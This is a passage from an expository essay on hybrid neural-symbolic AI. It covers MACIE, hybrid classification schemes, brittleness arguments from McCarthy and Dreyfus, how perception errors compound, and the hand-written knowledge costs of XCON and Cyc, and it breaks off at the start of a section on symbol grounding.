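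MACIE could still ask questions, as MYCIN did. Gallant illustrates this with three possible conclusions, G1 to G3, and three facts, V1 to V3. Each fact counts as +1 if true and −1 if false.

| Conclusion | Constant | Weight of V1 | Weight of V2 | Weight of V3 | Score when only V2 is known, and true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | −1 + 2 = 1 |
| G2 | −2 | 2 | −1 | −5 | −2 − 1 = −3 |
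| G3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | −4 | 1 + 3 = 4 |

The conclusion with the highest final score wins. G3 is 7 points ahead of G2, and the two missing facts can change that gap by at most 2, so MACIE rules out G2. It then prompts the user for V3. If V3 is true, G1 wins whatever the value of V1, and if V3 is false, G3 wins. On request, MACIE could also justify a conclusion by generating an if-then rule, such as "if V2 and V3, then G1" in this case. Gallant found it "amusing" that the knowledge base contained no such rules.

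Gallant's larger example was an imaginary lemonade factory with eight gauges, each wrong between 5 and 25 percent of the time. The system had to identify one of eight faults or report that everything was working. The training program repeatedly picked a situation, looked up the correct gauge readings and reversed some at random. Gallant made serious faults appear more often in training so the network would give them more weight.

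After about a minute of training, the network was right in about 810 of 1,000 noisy cases. Always reporting that everything was working would have been right in 513, and a network trained on perfect readings was right in about 750. Training on noisy readings made the network rely on combinations of gauges, so it could diagnose a hydrogen fault even when both hydrogen gauges looked normal, provided the other readings fitted such a fault. Gallant doubted that anyone could write equally good rules by hand but did not compare the network with a rule-based system.

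MACIE took true or false statements as input, such as "the temperature reading indicates a problem", so it did not solve the perceptual problem. Gallant also thought it suited diagnosis and classification better than tasks involving search or a sequence of steps, such as configuring a computer. It was therefore suited to much the same kind of task that Steels had assigned to statistical classifiers, and planning still required other programs.

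### How the 1990s classified hybrids

By the mid-1990s there were enough hybrids for several competing classifications. McGarry, Wermter and MacIntyre reviewed them in *Hybrid Neural Systems* (1999). Larry Medsker's 1994 scheme sorted hybrids mainly by how closely their parts were connected. In loosely coupled systems, a network and an expert system exchanged files, while in tightly coupled and fully integrated systems they shared memory. Melanie Hilario separated "unified" systems, in which networks did everything, from "hybrid" systems, which had distinct neural and symbolic parts, and sorted the latter by how data flowed between the parts.

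McGarry and colleagues criticised Medsker for leaving out the arrangement of the parts, and Hilario for using "hybrid" as the name of one class when every system in the scheme was a hybrid. They proposed three classes of their own:

- **Unified** systems use networks for all processing, including the symbolic reasoning.
- **Transformational** systems convert rules into a network or a network into rules. KBANN, for example, builds a network from roughly correct rules and then improves it by training on examples. McGarry and colleagues also put MACIE in this class.
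- **Modular** systems keep networks and rules as separate parts that exchange information. This class includes the front-end arrangement, and McGarry and colleagues put the vast majority of hybrids in it.

The simplest modular example McGarry and colleagues give is an industrial system similar to SCRuFFy, which used vibration sensors to diagnose worn or damaged bearings in large motors and fans. One program selected the most useful measurements, a network classified them, and rules turned the result into a report for maintenance staff. The builders trained the network on data from a test rig and later from real machines. McGarry and colleagues say that the system performed well and led to several large projects, but they give no error rates, and one of them, MacIntyre, helped build it.

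Other modular systems passed information in both directions. In a system by Henry Tirri, the expert system called a network when its ordinary rules could not classify the data, and the network's answer became a new fact. If that fact later proved wrong, the system could retrain the network with the correct label. Unlike SCRuFFy's expert system, Tirri's therefore influenced both when the network ran and what it learned.

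### Why interest faded

The decline is hard to date. In 1999, McGarry and colleagues still described "explosive growth" in the use of hybrids. Schmid, in *Hybridization Beyond Modularity* (2026), says only that research intensity has varied since the early 1990s and that the number of neurosymbolic AI papers has risen considerably in the past decade.

One weakness was that builders designed each hybrid for a particular job. *Interruptibility as a Constraint on Hybrid Systems* criticized this in 1993, noting that design choices made for one task may not carry over to another. The trend patterns SCRuFFy used for welding would have been little use in ALVINN, whose map alarms were likewise irrelevant to welding. Researchers had working examples but no general theory of how to divide a task or what the parts should exchange.

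Many of those who wanted such a theory worked on translating between logic and networks. *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2017) describes a cycle in which a program converts symbolic knowledge into a network, trains the network on examples, uses it to reason and then extracts symbolic knowledge from it. This is closer to KBANN than to SCRuFFy because the network itself does the reasoning. McGarry and colleagues found practical difficulties with this approach. Most unified systems did not scale to real problems, and extracted rules could not always concisely describe what a network had learned.

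Connecting trained networks to expert systems may also have become too ordinary to count as a research topic. Schmid leaves modular systems out of an updated classification because building complex AI systems from separate components is now a universal design principle. An engineer who connected a bearing classifier to a set of maintenance rules in 2000 would have had little reason to call the result a new kind of AI.

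The networks of the period also produced very few symbols for rules to use. SCRuFFy's network distinguished four conditions of one machine, and ALVINN could follow a road but could not read a street sign. People therefore still had to supply most of the information the rules required, as they did with ALVINN's map.

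## Why do rules fail on unforeseen cases, and does a learned front end help?

A rule covers only the conditions written into it, and nobody can think of every case in advance. A learned front end helps in part, because it can recognise things in raw data that no one knows how to describe in code. It does not help when the system has no symbol for what is happening, or when a rule is wrong. It also makes mistakes, which build up when a conclusion depends on many symbols.

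### MYCIN and the cholera patient

In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) called expert systems "brittle" because they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually give no sign that they have reached their limits.

McCarthy's main example was MYCIN. If a doctor entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, the program recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before the two weeks were over. McCarthy assumed that the doctor would know to treat the diarrhoea too and would look elsewhere for how to do it.

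The doctor had identified the germ correctly, so perception was not the problem. MYCIN had symbols for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but none for illness or death. Its rules therefore could not account for a disease that might kill faster than a drug could cure it.

New bacteria caused a simpler failure. Scientists came to understand the bacterium behind Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was complete. MYCIN printed "unrecognized response" when a doctor typed in a germ that was not on its list.

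McCarthy accepted that MYCIN did well when doctors used it as intended. The blind test by Yu and colleagues included only meningitis cases, which the rules covered, so it could not have revealed MYCIN's faults on cases outside those rules.

### The qualification problem

A programmer could add a rule about cholera, but McCarthy thought such exceptions would never run out. He called this the qualification problem. For example, under a rule that a person can cross a river in a rowboat, the boat needs oars, the oars must be unbroken and fit the rowlocks, and someone can always think of another condition.

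McCarthy (1980), in *Missionaries and Cannibals*, illustrates the problem with a well-known puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagines someone who proposes walking half a mile upstream and crossing a bridge, which the puzzle neither mentions nor rules out. If you exclude bridges, the person suggests a helicopter, and then a winged horse. When you give up and explain the intended solution, they object that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it.

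The car's rule, "if PEDESTRIAN or RED_LIGHT, then STOP", has the same weakness. A police officer may wave traffic through a red light. An engineer can add an exception for this, but the officer may be waving at a different lane, so the new rule needs an exception too.

### Dreyfus's argument from context

In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1992) argues that writing down more facts and rules would not solve the problem, because a program would still have to work out which ones mattered. He gives the example of a baseball manager who has a computer full of statistics. Late in a game, the manager replaces one batter with another, who hits a home run. The owner complains that the new batter had the lower average. The manager answers that the batter does better in day games, and it was a day game. The owner replies that the batter does worse against left-handed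 pitchers, and the pitcher was left-handed. The computer could supply many more such facts, but they would not settle which one should decide the matter.

Marvin Minsky proposed giving programs "frames", which are stored descriptions of typical situations. A frame for a birthday party would list the facts that normally matter at one. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, objects that the program would first have to recognise that it was dealing with a birthday party. It would need another frame to do that, another to select that frame, and so on without end.

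This regress is less of a problem for a system with a learned front end. It depends on the program recognising situations by applying rules or frames, but a trained classifier could label a scene BIRTHDAY_PARTY without using either. *Dreyfus Class Presentation 1/26/98* (1998), a set of course notes, attributes a similar idea to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, that recognising things by rules must eventually end in something a person simply recognises.

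However, a label for the situation only helps select what is *normally* relevant. The same notes give the example of predicting how a jockey will perform. The jockey's record matters, and the plants growing at the track do not, unless the jockey is allergic to goldenrod and the track has some. The designer of a racing program would probably not include GOLDENROD among its symbols.

Dreyfus also pointed out that people who know more about a situation usually find it easier to recall what is relevant, whereas a program that searches its stored facts takes longer as their number grows. This was one reason he expected Cyc, Douglas Lenat's huge project to write down common sense, to fail.

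### Which failures can a front end repair?

These arguments cover several different faults. In the car, they would look like this:

| Fault | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong symbol | A pedestrian is in the road, but the front end scores PEDESTRIAN near zero | A more accurate front end |
| Missing symbol | A cyclist is in the road, but the interface has no CYCLIST | A new symbol, training examples for it and a rule that uses it |
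| Wrong or missing rule | The front end reports an officer waving the car on, but no rule mentions officers | A change to the rules |

Better recognition corrects only wrong symbols. If the interface has no CYCLIST symbol, even a perfect network cannot pass one to the reasoner. If a rule is wrong, the system will take the wrong action even when the symbols are correct. In the cholera case, MYCIN lacked both the symbols and the rule it needed, so connecting it to a flawless automatic microscope would not have changed the result.

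Correcting wrong symbols is still a large improvement. The robot Shakey could find blocks only because its designers kept its rooms plain. Belle and Marcus, who criticise systems built from networks alone, describe the performance of neural networks in vision and speech over the past two decades as outstanding. A network trained on enough pictures of pedestrians can recognise one who is half hidden or wearing an unusual coat, even if no engineer thought of that case.

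A learned front end also makes it easier to add a missing symbol, such as one for cyclists, because developers can train it on labelled pictures instead of writing recognition code by hand. But someone must first notice that the symbol is missing, which may happen only after an accident.

### Unfamiliar inputs

A learned front end is also brittle. Belle and Marcus write that networks struggle in environments that differ from their training data, with results ranging from degraded performance to complete, sometimes catastrophic, failure. Engineers can keep retraining a network as conditions change, but this is often expensive, and they see no general solution. Belle and Marcus give no failure rates, so their account does not show how often this happens or how large the losses are.

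Dreyfus tells a story about an army project to train a network to spot tanks in a forest. The researchers photographed the forest without tanks on a cloudy day and with tanks on a sunny day. The trained network did well on pictures from those two days, including ones not used in training. It could not tell which new photographs showed tanks, apparently because it had learned to detect shadows.

Dreyfus gives no source for the story, so it is better treated as an illustration than as evidence. It shows that a good test score can mislead, because a network that relies on an accidental feature of the training pictures can still score well if the test pictures share that feature. A rule-based reasoner attached to this network would have received the label TANK on every sunny day and reasoned validly from it, even when there was no tank.

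Dreyfus concluded that trained networks, like rule-based systems, cannot recognise situations in which what they have learned no longer applies. He also thought the revived interest in neural networks was probably getting "its deserved chance to fail". That prediction was wrong, but Belle and Marcus make much the same complaint about unfamiliar situations more than thirty years later.

A classifier can be worse than MYCIN at signaling an unforeseen case. MYCIN's "unrecognized response" was unhelpful, but it alerted the doctor that something was wrong. Many classifiers divide a total probability of 1 among a fixed list of categories. If such a classifier is given a picture of a new bacterium, the bacteria on its list still share the whole probability, and the reasoner receives the name of one of them. Engineers can have the system reject any input whose highest score is low, but ordinary training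 does not ensure that unfamiliar inputs get low scores.

### How small errors add up

Even on familiar inputs, a front end that is right almost every time may not be good enough for a long chain of reasoning. Suppose a conclusion requires 20 symbols to be correct, each is correct 98 percent of the time, and the errors are independent. The probability that all 20 are correct is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

So at least one symbol is wrong in about a third of cases. The following table shows the probability that every symbol is correct for other reliabilities and numbers of symbols.

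| Reliability of each symbol | 5 symbols | 20 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 36% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

Changed conditions can therefore harm the whole system much more than a test of the front end alone would suggest. If rain reduced the reliability of each symbol from 98 to 95 percent, the chance of getting all 20 symbols right would fall from 67 to 36 percent.

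MYCIN's certainty factors, which are not probabilities, would have hidden this problem. MYCIN gave a rule's combined conditions the lowest value among them, so 20 conditions at 0.98 each would give 0.98 instead of the 0.67 that comes from multiplying them.

The figure of 67 percent depends on the errors being independent. If all the errors happened at the same moments, for example whenever there was fog, all 20 symbols would be right 98 percent of the time. If no two errors happened together, the figure would be 60 percent. Any other pattern gives a result between these two.

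The calculation also assumes that the conclusion needs every symbol. The car's stopping rule needs only PEDESTRIAN or RED_LIGHT, so if both are present and the front end misses one, the car still stops.

Designers can add this kind of redundancy on purpose. If three independent detectors vote on each symbol and each detector is right 98 percent of the time, the majority is right about 99.9 percent of the time. The chance that all 20 symbols are correct then rises to nearly 98 percent. Redundancy helps least when a condition such as fog affects all the detectors at once, because their errors are then not independent.

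### Can the reasoner learn its own rules?

John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, proposed a different solution in his 1986 paper "Escaping Brittleness". He wanted the program to learn its own rules. His "classifier system" is a collection of if-then rules. It describes the current situation as a message listing which of a fixed set of features are present, and all the rules that match the message can apply at once. The program strengthens rules that lead to good results and makes new ones by combining or generalising existing rules.

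In a book of the same year, Holland and colleagues claimed that this made it possible to avoid the brittleness "characteristic of most expert systems" (quoted in Bull, *Learning Classifier Systems*). Such a system could add some missing rules. For example, a simulated car that lost points for ignoring a police officer's signal might develop a rule for obeying it.

But the car could do this only if the message included a feature for the officer's signal. Learning the rules does not add to the list of features, so that symbol would still be missing. The program also can't correct a rule until the rule has produced a bad result, which may be acceptable in a simulator but not on a street.

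### Conclusions the reasoner can withdraw

McCarthy's own reply to the qualification problem was to change the logic. As he explains in *The Need for Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (1980), ordinary logic is "monotonic", meaning that new premises can add conclusions but never remove one. People, however, assume that a boat will work and change their minds when they see a leak.

McCarthy's method, called circumscription, allows a program to do something similar. The program assumes that the only things with a certain property are those that must have it, given the facts. For the rowboat, it works like this:

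1. The rule is that a boat can cross the river unless something prevents it.
2. Nothing in the known facts implies that something prevents it.
3. The program therefore assumes that nothing does, and concludes that the boat can cross.
4. If it then receives the fact that the boat leaks, and it has a rule that leaks prevent crossing, it withdraws the conclusion.

Circumscription excludes the bridge in the same way, since nothing in the puzzle implies that there is one. Whoever writes a rule no longer has to list every exception to it. But somebody still has to write the rule about leaks, and the front end has to be able to report a leak.

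Combining this method with a camera creates a new danger. In a puzzle, a reasoner can safely assume that anything the text leaves out does not exist. But when a front end reports no pedestrian, either the road is empty or the network has missed someone. A reasoner that treats every unreported obstacle as absent can infer that it is safe to drive on in both cases.

McCarthy recognised a version of this problem, and wrote that circumscription seems to be "a rule of inference" in puzzles but "a rule of conjecture" in life. A cautious program could look for more facts before acting on its assumption. Wu and Yu's robot planner does this when the front end's confidence is low, but this doesn't help when the front end assigns high confidence to a wrong output.

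### Probabilities instead of true or false

Attaching probabilities to symbols is a natural way to handle wrong ones, since it can let a self-driving car brake for a pedestrian it barely detects in fog. Belle and Marcus note that early work on probabilistic logic largely ignored where the probabilities came from. A trained network used as a front end can now supply them from data.

Belle and Marcus also warn that these logics have trouble scaling up. The calculation for the car added up four combinations of two symbols. With 20 true-or-false symbols, there are 1,048,576 combinations. Programs can often avoid listing them all, for example when symbols are independent, but this depends on the structure of the problem.

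McCarthy's more basic objection was that people have to think of a bridge or a sea monster before they can give it a probability. The same applies to the car, because its calculation covers only combinations of symbols on its list. If CYCLIST is missing, no combination includes a cyclist, but the probabilities still add up to 1. The network's scores may also be wrong. A score of 0.9 is useful if symbols with that score are correct nine times out of ten, but a network that meets this standard on clear days may not meet it in fog.

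### Rules that catch impossible combinations

The reasoner can also check the front end's output. Suppose the network gives RED_LIGHT a score of 0.6 and GREEN_LIGHT a score of 0.7 for the same traffic light. If the scores are independent, the probability that both are on is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. A rule that a light cannot be red and green at once requires that probability to be 0, so the reasoner can detect that there is an error.

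The system could discard the impossible combination and scale up the other three so that they add up to 1. "Green only" would then be the most likely, but 48 percent is a poor reason to drive on. It would be safer to treat the contradiction as a warning and slow down or take another image.

The ability to write such rules is a major part of the modern case for logic, but Belle and Marcus don't claim that logic is enough. The main challenges they list for purely logical AI include incomplete knowledge in almost every application and the difficulty of stating anything that is true without exception. Both are close to McCarthy's qualification problem, and learned perception does not remove them.

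Consistency rules also have exceptions. A faulty traffic light may show red and green together, and a system that rules this out will reject a correct observation. The rules also can't catch an error that leaves the description consistent. If the front end misses the only pedestrian, it gives a consistent description of an empty road. Rules that do catch errors may be written only after those errors appear, as when the sonar team behind SIAP wrote its corrective rules after seeing how its front end failed.

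## What did it cost to write the knowledge by hand?

Writing the knowledge by hand took far more work than the builders of large systems expected, and much of that work came after the first version was running. At the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation, about half of one expert system's 6,200 rules changed every year. The Cyc project spent about 2,000 person-years writing down common sense and did not reach its original goal. A learned front end would have saved little of this work, because nearly all of it went into the knowledge the systems reasoned with, rather than the interface.

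### Getting rules out of experts

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had helped build DENDRAL, described the work of a "knowledge engineer" in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977). A knowledge engineer acquires a specialist's knowledge, represents it in a program and uses it to construct and explain lines of reasoning. Acquiring the knowledge was so slow that researchers came to call it the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

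The usual procedure was a loop:

1. The engineer interviews a specialist or sets the specialist test cases.
2. The engineer turns the answers into if-then rules.
3. The program runs on further cases, and the specialist looks for wrong conclusions.
4. The engineer repairs the rules, checks that the repair has not spoiled other cases, and returns to the specialist.

Stefik and Conway (1982), in *Towards the Principled Engineering of Knowledge*, point out that this procedure assumes the knowledge already exists and that the engineer can find an expert who has it and can put it into words. The textbook chapter *Learning Linear Causal Models* notes that for some tasks there is nobody to interview.

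Experts struggle to put their knowledge into words because practised skills become automatic. A doctor who has seen hundreds of cases of meningitis may recognise the next one without going through any steps, and may reconstruct the reasons afterwards. Hubert Dreyfus thought that experts recognise thousands of particular cases and do not follow rules, even unconsciously. If he was right, an interviewer who presses them for rules gets the ones they learned as beginners, and more interviewing would never capture everything they know.

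Learned perception helps with part of this problem, because radiologists who cannot explain how they spot a tumour can still label X-rays to train a network. They must also say what should follow from the symbol TUMOUR, but that is closer to what medical textbooks already contain.

### XCON and the rules that kept changing

DEC's customers could choose from a wide variety of components for its VAX-11 computers, and their orders sometimes included incompatible parts or left out essential ones. Technical editors checked the orders by hand, which created a bottleneck, and DEC had repeatedly failed to automate the job. In December 1978, John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (not the Drew McDermott who called GOFAI a myth) started on a rule-based program called R1, which DEC later renamed XCON.

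McDermott's *The Formative Years* (1981) explains that XCON worked out what to add to an order or replace in it. It then drew diagrams showing how the 90 or so components of a typical system fitted together. Unlike MYCIN, XCON worked forwards, applying whichever rules matched the order so far and adding the results until the specification was complete.

An order is already a list of named parts, so XCON didn't need a perceptual front end. Its history therefore shows fairly cleanly how much work the rules alone required. The first three figures below come from *R1 And Beyond*, an account by Polit, a DEC employee. The last comes from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987).

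| Date | Rules | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | about 750 | Carnegie Mellon delivers the first version |
| About a year later | about 1,000 | DEC's own staff take over maintenance |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | XCON configures every VAX-11 made in the United States |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules change every year |

About 3,100 of XCON's 6,200 rules changed each year, or about 12 every working day. DEC kept bringing out new products, and each one could affect rules about cabinets, cables and power written years before. Soloway and colleagues report that XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change. DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, to make maintenance easier.

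Most of XCON's first maintainers were DEC engineers who were not experts in AI, and none knew the language the rules were written in. They needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain the system alone. DEC then set up fourteen weeks of classes followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit does not give the size of the XCON group, but judges that maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system.

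XCON still seems to have paid for itself. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a Middlesex University lecture page, reports that it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95 to 98 percent accuracy, and that it saved $25 million a year. A course text from the University of Auckland gives DEC's own figure of about $40 million a year, against a development cost of "many millions". Neither source explains how DEC calculated the savings, so the figures are rough. But even $25 million a year would have paid for 250 people at $100,000 each.

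### Cyc and the facts nobody writes down

XCON's rules covered only one company's products. In 1984 Douglas Lenat set out to write down the common sense that every expert system lacked, leaving a professorship at Stanford to do it. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued that machine learning and language understanding were hard to scale up because programs lacked a large base of real-world knowledge. People would have to write that base by hand. Once it was large enough, they expected Cyc to be able to read and then collect further knowledge with much less human help.

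*Cyc*, Liu's 2025 retrospective, reconstructs the project's first plan, in which a team of about 20 would encode 400 encyclopedia articles by 1988 and 30,000 by 1993, taking some 150 person-years in all. The team then realised that encyclopedias leave out the knowledge Cyc needed, because their writers assume that readers already have it.

*CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives examples of the missing knowledge: you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Lenat thought a program could not read without such facts. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" refers to the police, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", "they" refers to the demonstrators. Lenat wrote that statistics about words could not settle such questions, while a few facts about police and demonstrators made them trivial.

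Cyc's scale forced the team to give up methods that had worked in smaller systems. At first every assertion, meaning a fact or rule in Cyc's logical language, had a numerical certainty factor like MYCIN's. This became unmanageable once dozens of people were inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. A small difference between two numbers could decide which of two conflicting rules Cyc followed. The team replaced most of the numbers with assertions that were true by default, plus statements that one assertion was less likely than another. Cyc then compared the arguments for and against a conclusion.

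The team also split the knowledge into contexts, each with its own assumptions. Daylight and total darkness became separate contexts, for example, because "You can usually see people's noses" holds only in the first. To save work, the team looked for general statements that could replace many specific ones. Cyc had about 1,000 occupations. One assertion that occupations are usually unconnected, plus about 1,000 exceptions such as "surgeons are doctors", replaced around a million statements such as "surgeons are rarely masons".

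Even so, the knowledge base grew slowly for the effort involved:

| Date | Assertions | Total spent by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | about 1 million | 100 person-years |
| 2001–2002 | about 1.5 million | $60 million |
| Early 2020s | about 30 million | 2,000 person-years and $200 million |

The first row is from Lenat and the others are from Liu, who gathered the figures from decades of talks, articles and interviews. They work out to 10,000 assertions per person-year up to 1995 and 15,000 over the whole project, a modest gain for nearly forty years of better tools. However, Liu finds that new assertions became about seven times cheaper after 2015. This may be because Cyc's existing knowledge had begun to help, or because many of the later assertions recorded rules that businesses had already written down.

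### What Cyc could do

In 1995, a Cyc prototype could check a company's personnel tables for violations of common sense, such as a hiring date earlier than the employee's date of birth. The best-documented later use was at the Cleveland Clinic, where doctors used it to search for patients for medical studies. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) gives a sample request about a heart operation: "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window". Cyc was supposed to return the right patients along with the chain of reasoning that selected each one.

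Lenat later said that the clinic project had needed about 120,000 new assertions, but that 95 percent of the assertions Cyc used to answer questions were already in the system. If so, the earlier work was useful in a new field. But Lenat gave the 95 percent figure in a presentation, and nobody published a comparison with a system built from the new assertions alone.

The clinic system's front end was also weak. Cyc could not reliably translate a doctor's English into logic, so it offered possible fragments of the query and the doctor picked the right ones. In a 2006 test of automatic translation from English, human reviewers judged about half of the resulting sentences correct. Cyc was meant to get past the bottleneck of entering knowledge by hand by learning from text, but after millions of assertions it still could not read well enough. In 2023, people still had to check every new assertion.

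### How people judge the outcome

Liu concludes that Cyc failed and shows no evidence of general intelligence. Liu also finds that its known commercial uses relied on much the same methods as ordinary expert systems and database tools. The machine learning researcher Pedro Domingos called Cyc "the most notorious failure in the history of AI". Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who are far more sympathetic to symbolic methods, complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do.

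In *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021), Cycorp, the company Lenat founded to continue the project, defends Cyc as an alternative to machine learning. It argues that machine learning finds correlations instead of causes, needs large amounts of training data and cannot explain its results. This is marketing, but Cycorp did stay in business for decades by selling Cyc's services. Interest in the project's goal has also outlasted it. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) calls for a new general-purpose knowledge resource. James Hendler, who built SCRuFFy, is one of its 32 authors.

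Cyc missed its main target. In 1995 Lenat expected learning and language understanding to replace hand entry soon, but they never did. The prediction about pronouns also failed, because language models now resolve the pronouns in sentences like the one about the demonstrators without any hand-written facts about police. It is harder to say whether a large store of common sense makes an expert system more reliable, because Cycorp kept most of the evidence private.

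### "The Bitter Lesson"

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, turned histories like this one into a general argument. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, starts from the falling price of computation. Researchers tend to work as if the computing power available to them were fixed, and then human knowledge looks like one of the few ways to improve a program. But over a slightly longer period, far more computing power always arrives. Sutton draws four observations from the history of AI:

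1. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their programs.
2. This always helps in the short term and is personally satisfying.
3. In the long run progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach, which scales up search and learning.

Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only general methods for discovering things, not what people have already discovered. His second reason is that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so simple hand-made schemes for space, objects or other agents will always fall short.

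The evidence comes from four cases. In chess, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about twenty years later, when programs combined search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods displaced hand-coded knowledge of words, sounds and the vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. In vision, neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges and other hand-chosen features.

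The long-run trend in these cases is hard to dispute, but not every case fits it neatly. Harpy, for example, combined efficient search with a hand-written grammar and dictionary. Search is also one of GOFAI's own methods, so the chess and Go examples are evidence against hand-written knowledge but only weak evidence against symbols themselves.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019), arguing that human ingenuity was still present but had moved to a different place. An image network uses convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector everywhere in a picture, because its designers knew that an object can appear anywhere. Sutton accepts that networks build in convolution and certain invariances. The disagreement is partly about quantity, since these are a tiny amount of knowledge compared with 30 million assertions.

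Sutton's argument supports using a network for perception but counts against writing the rules by hand. It also counts against a hand-written interface, because a list of symbols such as PEDESTRIAN and RED_LIGHT is a human scheme for dividing up the street. If Sutton is right, a system that combines learned perception with hand-written rules and symbols will improve quickly while better networks reduce its perceptual errors, but the hand-written parts will then hold it back.

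It is unclear how far this applies to a system like XCON. All four of Sutton's cases are tasks in which a computer can play millions of games or researchers can collect huge numbers of examples with known answers. A company launching a new disk drive has no past orders for it to learn from, but its engineers already know which controller the drive needs. Writing a rule can then be the easiest way to get that knowledge into the program.

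### Learning the rules from data

One way around the bottleneck is to have a program learn the rules instead of writing them by hand. DENDRAL's builders tried this in the 1970s with Meta-DENDRAL, which learned rules about how molecules break up in a mass spectrometer. Chemists gave it molecules of known structure and their spectra. For each peak, the program listed the breaks that could have produced it. It then looked for rules that accounted for many peaks, starting with broad rules and adding conditions. Finally, it merged overlapping rules and removed those that predicted peaks missing from the spectra.

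Meta-DENDRAL found rules for a small family of steroids, and working chemists considered the rules useful. People had given the program a vocabulary of atoms and bonds and some limits on which breaks were plausible, but chemists did not need to be able to state the rules themselves.

Inductive logic programming, a field that Stephen Muggleton named in 1991, made this kind of learning general. The program receives background knowledge B, a set of positive examples E⁺ and a set of negative examples E⁻, all written in logic. It searches for a set of rules H such that

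- B and H together imply every example in E⁺, and
- B and H together imply no example in E⁻.

Suppose that a computer maker has records of orders that failed and orders that worked. The background knowledge lists what each order contained and which part needs which other part: a disk drive needs a controller, a printer needs a cable. The positive examples are the failed orders. A program could find this rule:

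fails(Order) ← contains(Order, X), needs(X, Y), not contains(Order, Y)

Under this rule, an order fails if it contains a part but lacks something that part needs. The rule isn't specific to any product, so it also covers a new disk drive once somebody adds one line to the list of needs.

Records contain errors, and a strict version of the two conditions would reject a good rule because of one mislabelled order. Programs for real data therefore have to tolerate some exceptions. The number of possible rules also grows very quickly with the number of symbols and conditions. If the facts about each case come from a camera, the program will also learn from the front end's mistakes. Rule induction fits Sutton's advice fairly well because it consists of search and learning, although people still choose the symbols.

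### Using knowledge that already exists

Gary Marcus has argued that much of the world's knowledge, from recipes to history to technology, is already in symbolic form, and that making a machine relearn all of it from raw data would be wasteful. Nobody needs to interview an expert to find out what is in a hospital's lists of drug interactions or a manufacturer's parts catalogue.

This works best for knowledge in tables or other formats a program can use directly. Prose is harder to use, as Cyc's first plan showed, because it leaves out what readers already know and somebody has to translate the rest into logic. The approach Marcus points to therefore saves more work on specialist knowledge than on common sense.

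A narrow field may also need only a small set of rules. MYCIN reached specialist level on meningitis with a few hundred, and *Tiger in a Cage* (Feigenbaum, 1993) states that expert systems often performed at world-class levels in narrow areas. Judging from XCON, how often a field changes seems to matter more than its size. DEC had to keep rewriting XCON's rules because it kept changing its products, while a set of 6,200 rules about anatomy might need few corrections from year to year.

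### Joining Cyc to a language model

Lenat's last answer to the bottleneck was to join Cyc to large language models, the kind of network behind ChatGPT. He and Marcus proposed this in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023). The language model would translate English into Cyc's logical language and suggest new assertions. Cyc would check the model's statements against its own knowledge, draw further conclusions from them and supply the explanations. Lenat and Marcus accepted that the models were often better than Cyc at understanding language. The paper offered no experiment to test the plan. Lenat died on 31 August 2023, according to Digital Watch's *Limits of Rule-Based AI*.

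The plan would put a learned front end where Cyc needed one, but Liu sees a near-contradiction in it. Lenat had argued for decades that nobody could translate ordinary English correctly without common sense, and that a network could not acquire common sense from scratch. If a network can now do the translation, by Lenat's reasoning it must already have much of the knowledge that Cycorp spent 2,000 person-years writing down.

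That would undercut the original case for writing the knowledge by hand. Cyc's reasoner would still be useful, because a network that translates single sentences well might make a mistake in a chain of fifty inferences, and Cyc can show each step.

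## Does a trained classifier give a symbol its meaning?

A trained classifier gives a symbol a working connection to the things it names, which a symbol typed in by a programmer lacks. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether that connection amounts to meaning. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made the best-known argument for joining neural networks to symbols, but he thought a classifier's output meant nothing until a system could combine it with other names into statements.

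Whether a trained classifier gives a symbol its meaning may not matter much for a car that only has to stop at the right moments. It matters more for claims about minds and for any system whose designers use a classifier to define its goal.

### Tokens with suggestive names

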